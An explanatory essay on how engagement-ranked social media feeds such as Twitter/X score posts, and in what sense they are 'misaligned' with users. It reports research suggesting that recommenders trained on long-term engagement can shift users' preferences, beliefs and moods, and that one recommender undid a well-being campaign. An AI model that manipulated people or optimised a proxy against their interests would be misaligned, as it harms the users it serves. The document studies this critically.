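# Misaligned ranking in social media feeds, and why it is a separate question from the platform's overall value

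## What does a social media ranking algorithm do, and what is it told to maximise?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn or X (called Twitter until July 2023). There are far more posts than anyone could read, so each company uses a ranking algorithm to choose which posts a user sees and in what order. Most large platforms rank mainly by engagement, meaning measurable reactions to a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The algorithm estimates how much engagement each post would get from the user and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top.

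Critics of engagement-based ranking object that people react to many posts they would rather not see. Its defenders answer that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. This dispute is easily confused with a larger one over whether social media is good for people at all. The ranking algorithm itself can be described fairly exactly, because on 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of its ranking code and, separately, its scoring formula. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published such a formula before. He judged the underlying system to be standard, of the kind most platforms use.

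### One post's route to the screen

Suppose someone posts clear instructions for claiming a refund on a delayed train, and a commuter who has never heard of the author opens the app. In its 2023 account of the system, Twitter put the daily supply at roughly 500 million tweets, which a first stage cuts to about 1,500 candidates for each reader. On average, half come from accounts the reader follows, with a preference for authors the reader is likely to interact with. The rest come from accounts the reader doesn't follow. The refund post can become one of these candidates if people the commuter follows, or people with similar tastes, have engaged with it. It can also be selected through shared interests. Twitter sorted its users into some 145,000 overlapping communities, from small groups of friends to the hundreds of millions who follow news or pop culture, and used a post's popularity within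 a community to find other readers for it.

A neural network then predicts how the commuter will react to each candidate post. The network is a statistical model with about 48 million adjustable numbers. Twitter trained it continuously on records of how users had reacted to earlier tweets. It takes in thousands of details about the reader, the author and the post, and outputs ten probabilities for each candidate. For the refund post, these include the chances that the commuter will like it, reply to it, or retweet it, which passes it on to their own followers.

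The system then combines the ten probabilities into one score and sorts the candidates by it. Next, it applies filters and adjustments to keep the feed varied, and finally it mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. Twitter ran this sequence about five billion times a day, in under 1.5 seconds on average.

Other companies use the same template with their own signals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a language model now summarises each LinkedIn member's profile and posting history, and that the system matches posts by people outside the member's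 network against that summary.

### The score

The step from many probabilities to one number is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The Σ is an instruction to do the multiplication for every kind of action and add up the results. Social Media Today, a trade publication, listed the positive weights of the 2023-era formula. The largest by far, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engages with. A plain reply carried 13.5. Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to something there carried 12, clicking into the conversation and reacting 11, and staying in it for at least two minutes 10. A retweet had a weight of 1, a like 0.5, and watching half of a video 0.005. Predicted complaints, such as a tap on "show less often" or a report, pulled the score down. (Facebook had already moved its own weights towards comments in 2018.)

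The table compares the refund instructions with a second post, in which a stranger says that commuters who complain about late trains are lazy and should get up earlier. The weights are Twitter's from 2023. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the sum leaves out the other actions.

| Action (weight) | Refund instructions: probability → points | Insult to commuters: probability → points |
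|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.20 → 0.100 | 0.04 → 0.020 |
| Retweet (1.0) | 0.04 → 0.040 | 0.02 → 0.020 |
| Reply (13.5) | 0.01 → 0.135 | 0.06 → 0.810 |
| Score | 0.275 | 0.850 |

The commuter is five times as likely to like the useful post about refunds as the insult, and twice as likely to share it. The insult still scores three times as high because the commuter is more likely to reply to it, and replies add far more to the score than anything else. The formula counts angry and grateful replies equally. If the reply weight were 2, the posts would tie, and if it were any lower, the useful post would rank first.

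JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of X's more recent code, explains that each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of reactions the post has already collected. One reply therefore does not count as much as 27 likes, even though replies have a weight of 13.5 and likes 0.5. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score, so some of the 13.5 offsets the rarity of replies. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports averages of 3.81 replies and 39.35 likes per tweet for 40 million election-related tweets from 2024, which makes likes about ten times as common. If the predictions track those frequencies, replies would contribute roughly 2.6 times as much as likes to the average score, well below the 27-to-1 ratio of the weights.

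Li and Gao, who rebuilt the 2023 scoring system to experiment on it, separate two jobs within it. The first is forecasting how a reader will react, which can be done accurately or inaccurately. The second is setting the weights, which is "a judgment made by the platform" about what each reaction is worth. If the commuter really is six times as likely to answer the insulting train post, a better forecasting model will not move that post down the feed, but a different weight might. Because the score is a sum, plenty of one reaction can always make up for a shortage of another, at a rate the weights fix in advance. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility.

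### X's published code in 2026

Narayanan described the limits of the 2023 release at the time. Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because its staff adjusted them often. It did not release the trained models because doing so would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders could therefore learn how the algorithm ranked posts but could not run it to see which posts it would show to whom.

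X published a new version on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land (2026) reported. X kept the weighted sum but replaced the old prediction model with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its sister company's model Grok. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could really use it for auditing. X partly addressed that complaint in August by adding the working weights.

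The weight on a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. In the example above, if the other two weights stay the same, the refund instructions now score 0.19 and the insult 0.34, so the insult still ranks higher. Li and Gao found much the same on a larger scale. When they put the 2026 weights into their simulation of the feed, the correlation between the old and new orderings of posts was 0.995, where 1 would mean no change.

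Other parts of the August code have no counterpart in the 2023 formula. By JOPR's count, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. One is the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at it, and each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score. The 2023 formula appeared to ignore viewing time, which Narayanan considered a point in its favour. After adding up the scores, the system multiplies those of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. The system may also raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. It keeps fifty posts after ranking but shows only 35, because a separate set of visibility rules then removes some.

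The negative weights are large. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, found in his thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Even at the August figure, a one per cent chance that the commuter would tap "not interested" on the insult takes 0.43 off its score, more than the 0.34 it had gained. So a formula that rewards replies does not necessarily put an infuriating post on top. That depends on whether the model predicts that readers will reject the post as well as answer it, and many people who answer an insult never tap "not interested". Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which would cancel their reply points, though he could not confirm that X had switched on the final step.

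### How a company settles on the weights

Companies use A/B tests to try out weights, such as 13.5 or 5.0 for a reply, because no theory gives the right number. A company picks two groups of users at random, leaves one group's feed as it is, and changes a single thing for the other, such as doubling the weight on shares. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the change. If the new version does better on the measures the company cares about, the company gives it to everyone.

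A ranking system therefore has objectives at two levels. It scores each post by the weighted sum, and the company chooses the weights to improve whatever it measures in its tests. Milli and colleagues describe platforms as testing for retention, or whether users keep coming back. They also report that in randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. According to JOPR, X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, so a company could in principle measure survey answers as well as time spent and visits.

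Time and return visits matter to these companies because most of them make their money mainly from advertising. Ads appear between posts, so the more a user scrolls, the more ads the company can show. If an app places one ad after every ten posts, a user who scrolls past 200 posts a day sees 20 ads and a user who scrolls past 300 sees 30. At the same price per ad, the second user brings in 50% more revenue.

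The link is looser than that arithmetic suggests. Advertisers pay more for some audiences than for others, and they care about what their ads appear next to. According to JOPR, X's software can reorder ordinary posts after ranking them so that ads appear only beside posts it classes as safe for brands. A user who quits the app next month will also see no more ads, so a company has a commercial reason to watch retention as well as today's minutes.

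### The chronological feed

Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It needs no predictions or weights. Early Twitter offered only this kind of feed, and X still offers one called "Following".

A chronological feed differs from the ranked feed in both the order of posts and the pool they come from, since it leaves out strangers' posts. Studies that compare the two feeds are therefore comparing both differences at once. In a chronological feed, the commuter would have seen either of the train posts only if someone they follow had shared it. Showing the newest posts first also has side effects. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty places, and a close friend's only post of the week ends up far down the feed if it went up overnight. But the order doesn't depend on a guess about the reader's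 reactions, so the feed's contents follow from which accounts the reader chose and when each post went up.

### Three meanings of "what users want"

A woman keeps a tin of biscuits on her desk and eats four every afternoon. Judging only by her behaviour, an observer would conclude that she wants four biscuits a day. That is her revealed preference, what a person seems to want based on what they do. If asked, she says she wants to stop eating biscuits, which is her stated preference. Suppose she then thinks it over properly. She wants to eat less sugar but likes the ten minutes with colleagues that go with the biscuits, so she decides that the tin should live in the kitchen and that one biscuit with tea is about right. That is her reflective preference, what she would endorse wanting after thinking it over, and it differs from both her habit and her first answer.

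Engagement-based ranking uses the first of these. Milli and colleagues describe such a system as treating a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it, so the commuter's angry reply counts in favour of showing similar posts. A survey that asks "do you want to see posts like this?" collects stated preferences. No method measures reflective preferences directly. A survey gets closer to them than a click does when people think about their answers, but it fails to capture them when people answer in haste or give the answer that flatters them.

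Whether people engage with a post, what they say about it in a survey and what they think of it later often agree. Someone who likes a friend's wedding photograph would probably tell a survey that they were glad to see it, and would probably still think so the next day. But the three can differ. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that X's feed favours posts that run against its users' values.

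## In what sense is an engagement-ranked feed misaligned, and with which of a user's wants?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals of the people it should serve. Misalignment is a narrower fault than uselessness. A feed that showed posts at random would serve its readers badly, but only because it didn't sort them. Critics of engagement-based ranking say the algorithm is very good at maximising engagement, but that engagement is a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal) and departs from readers' interests. A post insulting commuters could score higher than one explaining how to get a refund, even if the algorithm forecast engagement correctly for both.

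Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this functional misalignment, in which the system works as designed but optimises signals that differ systematically from what people value.

### Who makes the claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once posted that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs" (quoted in the technology newsletter jasmi.news). He gave his reasons in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman wrote that solving alignment means getting AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He argued that feeds fail this test because they track people's short-term preferences very well and keep them scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term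 preference".

Altman's own company, OpenAI, launched a video feed called Sora in the autumn of 2025 while voicing worries about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*). It scrapped the app the following March. Neither the post nor the essay measures the gap Altman describes, so they are best read as clearly stating a hypothesis.

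Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the bolder claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing a person than by finding out what they like and offering more of it. Someone with predictable tastes is easier to supply with items they will click, and people with extreme political views, he thought, tend to be more predictable. He wrote that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which here means the user's mind. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) took that sentence as its starting point.

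*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) presents the most technical version. It proposes that designers of recommender systems, which include feed-ranking algorithms, should borrow from research on AI alignment. Researchers in that field study whether a system's behaviour matches the values of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The paper names users, the system's designers and society as a whole as a recommender's principals, and their goals can conflict. Altman, by contrast, judges the feed by one person's long-term preference, and Russell judges it by what the person wanted before the algorithm began to influence them.

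### Aligned with the company

Discussing Altman's essay, Mowshowitz objected that feeds are "clearly aligned to the companies in question". The company asks for engagement and gets it. jasmi.news cites a definition by Paul Christiano, who pioneered language model alignment at OpenAI, under which a system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If H is the company, an engagement-ranked feed can count as aligned.

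Calling a feed "misaligned" is incomplete without saying with whom, since a system can satisfy its owner and still fail the people who rely on it. Suppose a bank pays its financial advisers commission on expensive funds. An adviser who sells those funds to every client does what the bank wants but gives the clients bad advice. The clients have a complaint because they trusted the adviser to choose for them. Users of a feed also rely on it to choose for them, since they cannot look through everything themselves, and X calls the result "For You". The same complaint does not apply to a supermarket that arranges its shelves to sell, because shoppers can walk over and look at the other shelves.

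In a reply to Altman that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland had a different complaint about the example. He worries most that nobody will be able to give a superintelligent system any chosen goal at all, whereas feeds make the problem look like a choice between short-term and long-term goals. His complaint is fair, because a company that wants fewer strangers' posts in its feed can lower those posts' scores, as X does. Feeds show what happens when a system competently pursues a poor target, but they offer little evidence on whether people could set a better target for a much more powerful system.

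Has anything gone wrong technically, then? That depends on how the ranking and the users' interests came apart.

Sometimes the company's goal conflicts with what users want. Suppose managers know that people regret their third hour of scrolling, but keep tuning the feed for time spent because the third hour carries as many advertisements as the first. The feed is working as the managers intend. A better prediction model would not change their goal, but law, competition or a different source of revenue might.

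A company can also want the right thing and measure it badly. Stray and colleagues describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases. Early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, on the reasonable theory that people click on what interests them, and so rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. To correct this, Yahoo and Facebook began to count how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than any hand-made measure. Such fixes can create new problems. Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Bad measurement does not require a profit motive. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, points out that the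 algorithms of non-profits and governments also fall short, and traces much of the trouble to the assumption that behaviour shows what people rationally prefer.

The system may also raise its metric in a way nobody planned. Russell's user with increasingly extreme politics would be an example, but whether this can happen depends on how a company trains its system. Twitter's 2023 formula scored each post separately, so it gave no direct credit for making a reader more predictable next month. A system trained to maximise a person's engagement over many weeks would get that credit. Russell, Micah Carroll and other researchers studied recommenders of this kind with simulated users and found that some shift users' preferences, beliefs and moods, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Simulations show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it operates on a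 real platform.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a well-being campaign that changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended each day to users in the trial. The campaign made the recommender show videos it would otherwise have passed over, which gave it new data for raising engagement. The recommender learned from how users reacted, and its adjustments reversed the campaign's intended effect. The study measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether users ended up worse off.

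One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what the company would do if it learned that users regret watching a certain kind of video. A company that had been measuring the right thing badly would welcome the evidence and change the ranking, while one that wanted viewing time would first ask how much of it the change would lose. So "nothing has gone wrong technically" may be true of a feed knowingly tuned for time, but it is false of clickbait that the company itself regards as a defect. A company can also move from the first position to the second if it discovers the defect and keeps it because it is profitable.

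### The case for judging by behaviour

Whether a feed is misaligned with its users depends on which of their wants should count. If what people do defines what they want, then a feed that predicts engagement accurately gives users what they want by definition, and no survey could show otherwise.

There are good reasons to trust people's choices over their survey answers. Someone who spends an evening on one series gives up the chance to watch another, while someone who tells a survey that they want documentaries doesn't have to watch any. Morewedge and colleagues mention that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and end up streaming lowbrow ones. They read this as a conflict between "shoulds" and "wants". A defender of revealed preference would say that streaming is the better evidence of who viewers are, because the watch list reflects who they would like to be.

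Behaviour can also reveal wants that people could not have stated. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosopher's critique of engagement signals, includes the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. She could not have reported this in a survey beforehand. Morewedge and colleagues, who are also critics, accept that people often have no access to the processes behind their own intuitive decisions, so they recommend combining survey answers with behavioural data rather than relying on surveys alone.

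Overriding people's clicks in favour of what they would want on reflection risks paternalism, because the company has to decide what reflection would produce, and its staff may pass off their own tastes as the users'. Stray and colleagues see this danger in current practice, where designers fix the problems that they and their social circles notice. But leaving the feed ranked by engagement is not neutral either. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, argue that a feed optimised for clicks, shares and likes favours content that excites or provokes, and so puts enjoyment and novelty ahead of other things people value, such as caring for others. This does not settle who should choose the values a feed promotes.

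The argument that choices reveal wants because they require a sacrifice fits some behaviour much better than other behaviour. Buying a book takes money and some thought. Pausing for twelve seconds over a video takes neither, and Brown doubts that it counts as a decision at all. A ranking algorithm that learns from viewing time therefore learns from some of the least demanding choices people make. Stray and colleagues observe that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often require very little of the user, as with endless scrolling and autoplay.

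### Regret, and wants about wants

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions alone. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the point to feeds. Suppose a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may like such videos and want more. The video may have caught their eye even though they think it a waste of time, or they may have watched it because they hated it. They may not have been watching at all, because their spouse had started talking. The viewing record is the same in each case, and a system with no other information will recommend similar videos.

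Circumstances also shape behaviour. People put more into their pensions when the money comes out of future pay rises than out of present income. Morewedge and colleagues note that an algorithm would infer that people like to save if it learned from workers on the first scheme, and the opposite if it learned from workers on the second. The workers' underlying preferences could be the same.

A further objection is that people may have wanted what they clicked on without wanting to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for another cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug, takes it, and wishes that the craving did not move him. Frankfurt called this man a "passive bystander" to the forces at work in him. A willing addict might take the same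 drug just as often and be glad of the craving. Data on their drug use would not distinguish the two men, but Frankfurt considered the difference important because only the willing addict acts on a desire he endorses.

Altman has described something similar in himself, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). He made himself use TikTok to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. Ten minutes before bed became an hour, and then three hours on a Saturday afternoon. He told a podcast that he was enjoying it in the moment "like a drug", and he deleted the app. He chose both to watch for three hours and to delete the app, so revealed preference does not settle which choice reflected what he really wanted. An algorithm that counted viewing time would have scored every minute he watched as a success.

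Second-order desires can mislead. A viewer may wish to want subtitled films only because their friends watch them, and Brown also accepts that people form some preferences only when asked about them. Nor do people always prefer the more virtuous option on reflection. Someone who reads the sports pages after work, when economics is more than they can face, may decide that this is reasonable, and the woman with the biscuits thought it over and decided to keep having one with her tea.

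A system that has data only on behaviour cannot distinguish the desires people endorse from the ones they don't, so it will go wrong wherever the two lead to different choices. Brown's argument supports this claim, but not the stronger conclusion that present recommenders put people at odds with their second-order desires "by design". How often the two kinds of desire lead to different choices has to be measured.

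The most defensible standard is reflective preference, with behaviour and survey answers treated as evidence of it. Defenders of revealed preference have to give up the claim that clicks are conclusive, but they keep most of what they care about, because clicks remain informative and a company needs a good reason to discount them.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

People can say they want to use social media less without having to act on it, but an experiment can give them a way to do so. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind, run in 2020. It tracked American adults aged 18 to 64 in their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over a series of three-week periods. A 2026 Hamilton Project policy brief by the same three economists, also titled *Digital addiction*, gives the number of participants as 1,933.

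The economists tested for two marks of addiction. One is habit formation, where using something now makes a person use it more later. They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect if people had partly lost a habit. Participants had learned three weeks in advance whether they would get the bonus, so anyone who understood their own habit had a reason to start cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. But the economists concluded that people pay little attention to habit formation.

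The other mark is a self-control problem: people intend to use something less but don't follow through. To test for this, the economists gave some participants a phone function that let them set daily time limits for each app, which they usually could not override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. Access to the function cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

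Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the measured reduction. One reason the estimate can be larger is that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so they don't set limits to prevent lapses they don't foresee.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that use reveals preference. Setting a limit is also a choice, and it has a downside, because the phone will later block an app that its owner wants to open. The same person has therefore revealed two contradictory preferences. Defenders of that view can fairly reply that, by the model's estimate, 69% of use has nothing to do with self-control problems, and that more than a fifth of participants did not keep binding limits.

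The experiment also provides limited evidence about ranking, because Allcott and colleagues did not compare one feed with another. Some of the time they measured was spent in web browsers, which have no feed, and people might overuse a chronological feed too. They measured how long people spent, and a person can spend too long on an app and still be glad to have seen each post. The results bear on ranking indirectly, because a company that chooses its ranking weights to increase time spent will count the minutes people tried to prevent as evidence that the weights are good.

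### Americans' preferences between the two feeds

In a 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds, 26% preferred algorithmic ones, and 28% chose neither. Among the heaviest social media users, more preferred algorithmic feeds (44%) than chronological ones (38%).

Critics can point to a twenty-point margin against the way most large platforms order their feeds, and can attribute heavy users' approval to habit. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an article on the poll, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it, in which case the algorithm is partly responsible for their approval. Defenders can say that the people with the most experience of algorithmic feeds like them best, and that those who find the algorithm useful spend more time with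 it. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they became heavy users. Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so if heavy users differ in age from everyone else, part of the gap between them may have little to do with use.

The poll measures a stated preference between two formats. Someone who prefers a chronological feed to today's algorithm might prefer a better algorithm to both. Another person might choose the chronological feed to avoid strangers' posts and not care how the rest are ordered.

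### Failing the user and failing other people

Altman's essay describes harm to a person who scrolls against their own long-term preference. In a later remark quoted in ArnoldIT's *How Frisky Will AI Become?* (2025), he put others first, saying that feed algorithms had bad consequences for "society as a whole, and maybe even individual users". These harms are separate, and a feed can cause either one alone. A feed fails a man who watches cooking videos until two in the morning and regrets it, even if it harms nobody else. A commuter who answers an insult about late trains may enjoy the argument and still be glad of it the next day. The feed has served that commuter well, though perhaps it has harmed the people abused in the replies.

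Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities. Stray and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Every driver may get the fastest route home, but residents who don't use the app have to live with the congestion. Lerman argues that feeds do something similar on a large scale, because accurate predictions about individuals add up to polarisation and hostility between groups. Lerman offers this as a framework that draws together earlier research, not as a new test of the effect. Mowshowitz argues that even a feed that matched each user's true preferences could conflict with what people collectively want, for instance by being so good that everyone spends too much time on it.

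The boundary is slightly blurry, because people also have wants about what others see. A user who flags a false story has already seen it and is usually trying to keep it from other readers. Still, the two failures call for different evidence and often for different remedies. Interviews with users might show that they regret what they watched, but wouldn't measure the harm to people who weren't interviewed. If a platform let everyone set their own ranking, the man with the cooking videos could ask for fewer of them after midnight, but the commuter could ask for more arguments.

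## How does learning from behaviour lead a ranking away from what users value?

A company that ranks posts by engagement can fail its users even if it only wants to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, so even a kind host can make matters worse by refilling it. If the guest had been eating salad, a refill would probably have been right.

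### A model of someone scrolling

The three researchers turn this into a mathematical model in which a user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user actually wants, so it roughly plays the part of reflective preference. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the probability that a post appeals to system 1.
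- *q*, or span, is the probability after each post that system 2 still has something to gain from another. Otherwise system 2 is done, and further posts are worth nothing to it.
- *v* is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time a post takes.

If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 takes over, and the user leaves if system 2 is done. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the whole visit to be worth the time, including any part that system 1 will control.

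A visit therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1−*q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then holds the user for another *p*/(1−*p*) posts on average, and each of those wastes *W*. Adding the two parts gives:

posts viewed = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

user's gain = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the gain would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

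A ranking algorithm affects these quantities by changing the mix of posts. Suppose a company tries two new mixes, each on a different group of users. The numbers below are invented, with *W* set at 1, but the results follow from the formulas.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Posts viewed | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| More posts that are hard to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
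| More posts on subjects the user wants to pursue | 0.5 | 0.875 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

Both changes raise viewing by half, so they look equally good in the company's data on session length. But one cuts what the user gets from a visit by a third, while the other raises it by two thirds.

Suppose the company keeps making posts harder to stop watching. At a *p* of 0.9, the user views 14 posts, but their gain from the visit is only 1. Just above 0.91, a visit is no longer worth making, so viewing drops from 15 posts to none. The model can explain why people use an app more and more and then delete it, as Sam Altman did with TikTok.

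Posts with a strong pull can still be good for the user, because they may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, with *q* still at 0.8, the user's gain grows until *p* reaches about 0.55. After that it shrinks, while the number of posts viewed keeps growing until *p* reaches about 0.94, where the gain is zero. A company that sees engagement and satisfaction rise together at first therefore can't assume that they always will.

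Engagement can also mislead without any extra appeal to impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of videos to the end because the answer is spread across them, when one short video would have done. In the model, the series has a longer span (*q*) and a lower value (*v*). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the most engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it has either more moreishness or both a longer span and a lower value.

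### Why good intentions are not enough

The company in this model earns nothing from advertising and cares only about its users' gain. It still goes wrong because it can see how long people stay but not what they get out of it. If no posts were very moreish and all were about equally valuable, maximising engagement would give users nearly the best feed possible, but the company can't tell from session lengths alone whether those conditions hold. A browser add-on written purely to help users would make the same mistake with the same data.

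Surveys could give the company some of the missing information. If users' reported satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, that pattern suggests, under the model, that the posts are valuable but also hard to stop watching.

The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate *p* for any real platform. It also assumes that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth, so they are never worse off for having the app. They can still get 6 from a visit when another ranking would have given them 15. Allcott and colleagues found that people are only partly aware of their own self-control problems, so real users probably do worse, and some will open the app when a visit isn't worth it.

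### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) treat the puzzle of Sen's smoker as a general problem for machine learning. An inversion problem arises when a system's real goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour.

They compare inferring what users want from their clicks to using sonar. A submarine crew wants to know what surrounds the vessel but has only the times that sound waves take to return. Physics explains how distance and the water's temperature, pressure and salinity produce those times, so the crew can work back to the distances. A company with billions of clicks has plenty of data but lacks an equally good theory of how wants produce clicks.

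More data alone can't fill that gap. A million more records of the smoker's behaviour would help predict his next cigarette but wouldn't show whether he was glad he smoked it. The same problem affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so a system that perfectly predicts what they will say about an X-ray also copies the mistakes they make when tired.

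Balancing many goals in one formula is not enough either, because no choice of weights can add something that none of the predictions measures. Measuring several kinds of behaviour still helps, because some take more thought than others. If people often click on a certain kind of post but seldom read to the end, the company has a reason to trust those clicks less. Some newer rankers are designed to infer directly what users would value on reflection.

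Kleinberg and colleagues say they struggled to think of cases in which behaviour reveals the relevant mental state. That seems too pessimistic about feeds, where the two often agree, as with the friend's wedding photograph. A ranker can learn a good deal from such cases. The harm from the inversion problem depends on how often what users click on differs from what they want, and on whether it differs in a consistent direction.

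### Rankings trained on hurried choices

Haste could push clicks in a consistent direction. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested whether hurried choices train more biased rankings. They studied people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions than in considered ones.

In their laboratory experiments, participants chose four films from a list of recommendations. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender. They gave some participants fifteen minutes and told them this was plenty. Others had five minutes, with a large clock counting down in milliseconds. In the first experiment, with 981 participants, people without time pressure chose films recommended by their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films.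 Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and compared their rankings for the same set of new participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

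In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no statistically significant favouritism with or without time pressure, yet the two algorithms still moved own-group recommendations up by 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the random variation, and that sorting can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a difference of several places. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can magnify a slight tendency, but weaker evidence about the effect of haste, because the hurried men's choices were no more biased than the unhurried men's.

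Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned two larger experiments of 1,600 white men each. The hurried group would have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically.

Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Facebook ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when users had rated them equally. Own-race posts from the least-wanted quarter appeared nearly as high as other-race posts from the next quarter up. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know, a feature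 that suggests new friends, which users said they approached more deliberately. They found the same contrast in India between Hindu and Muslim users.

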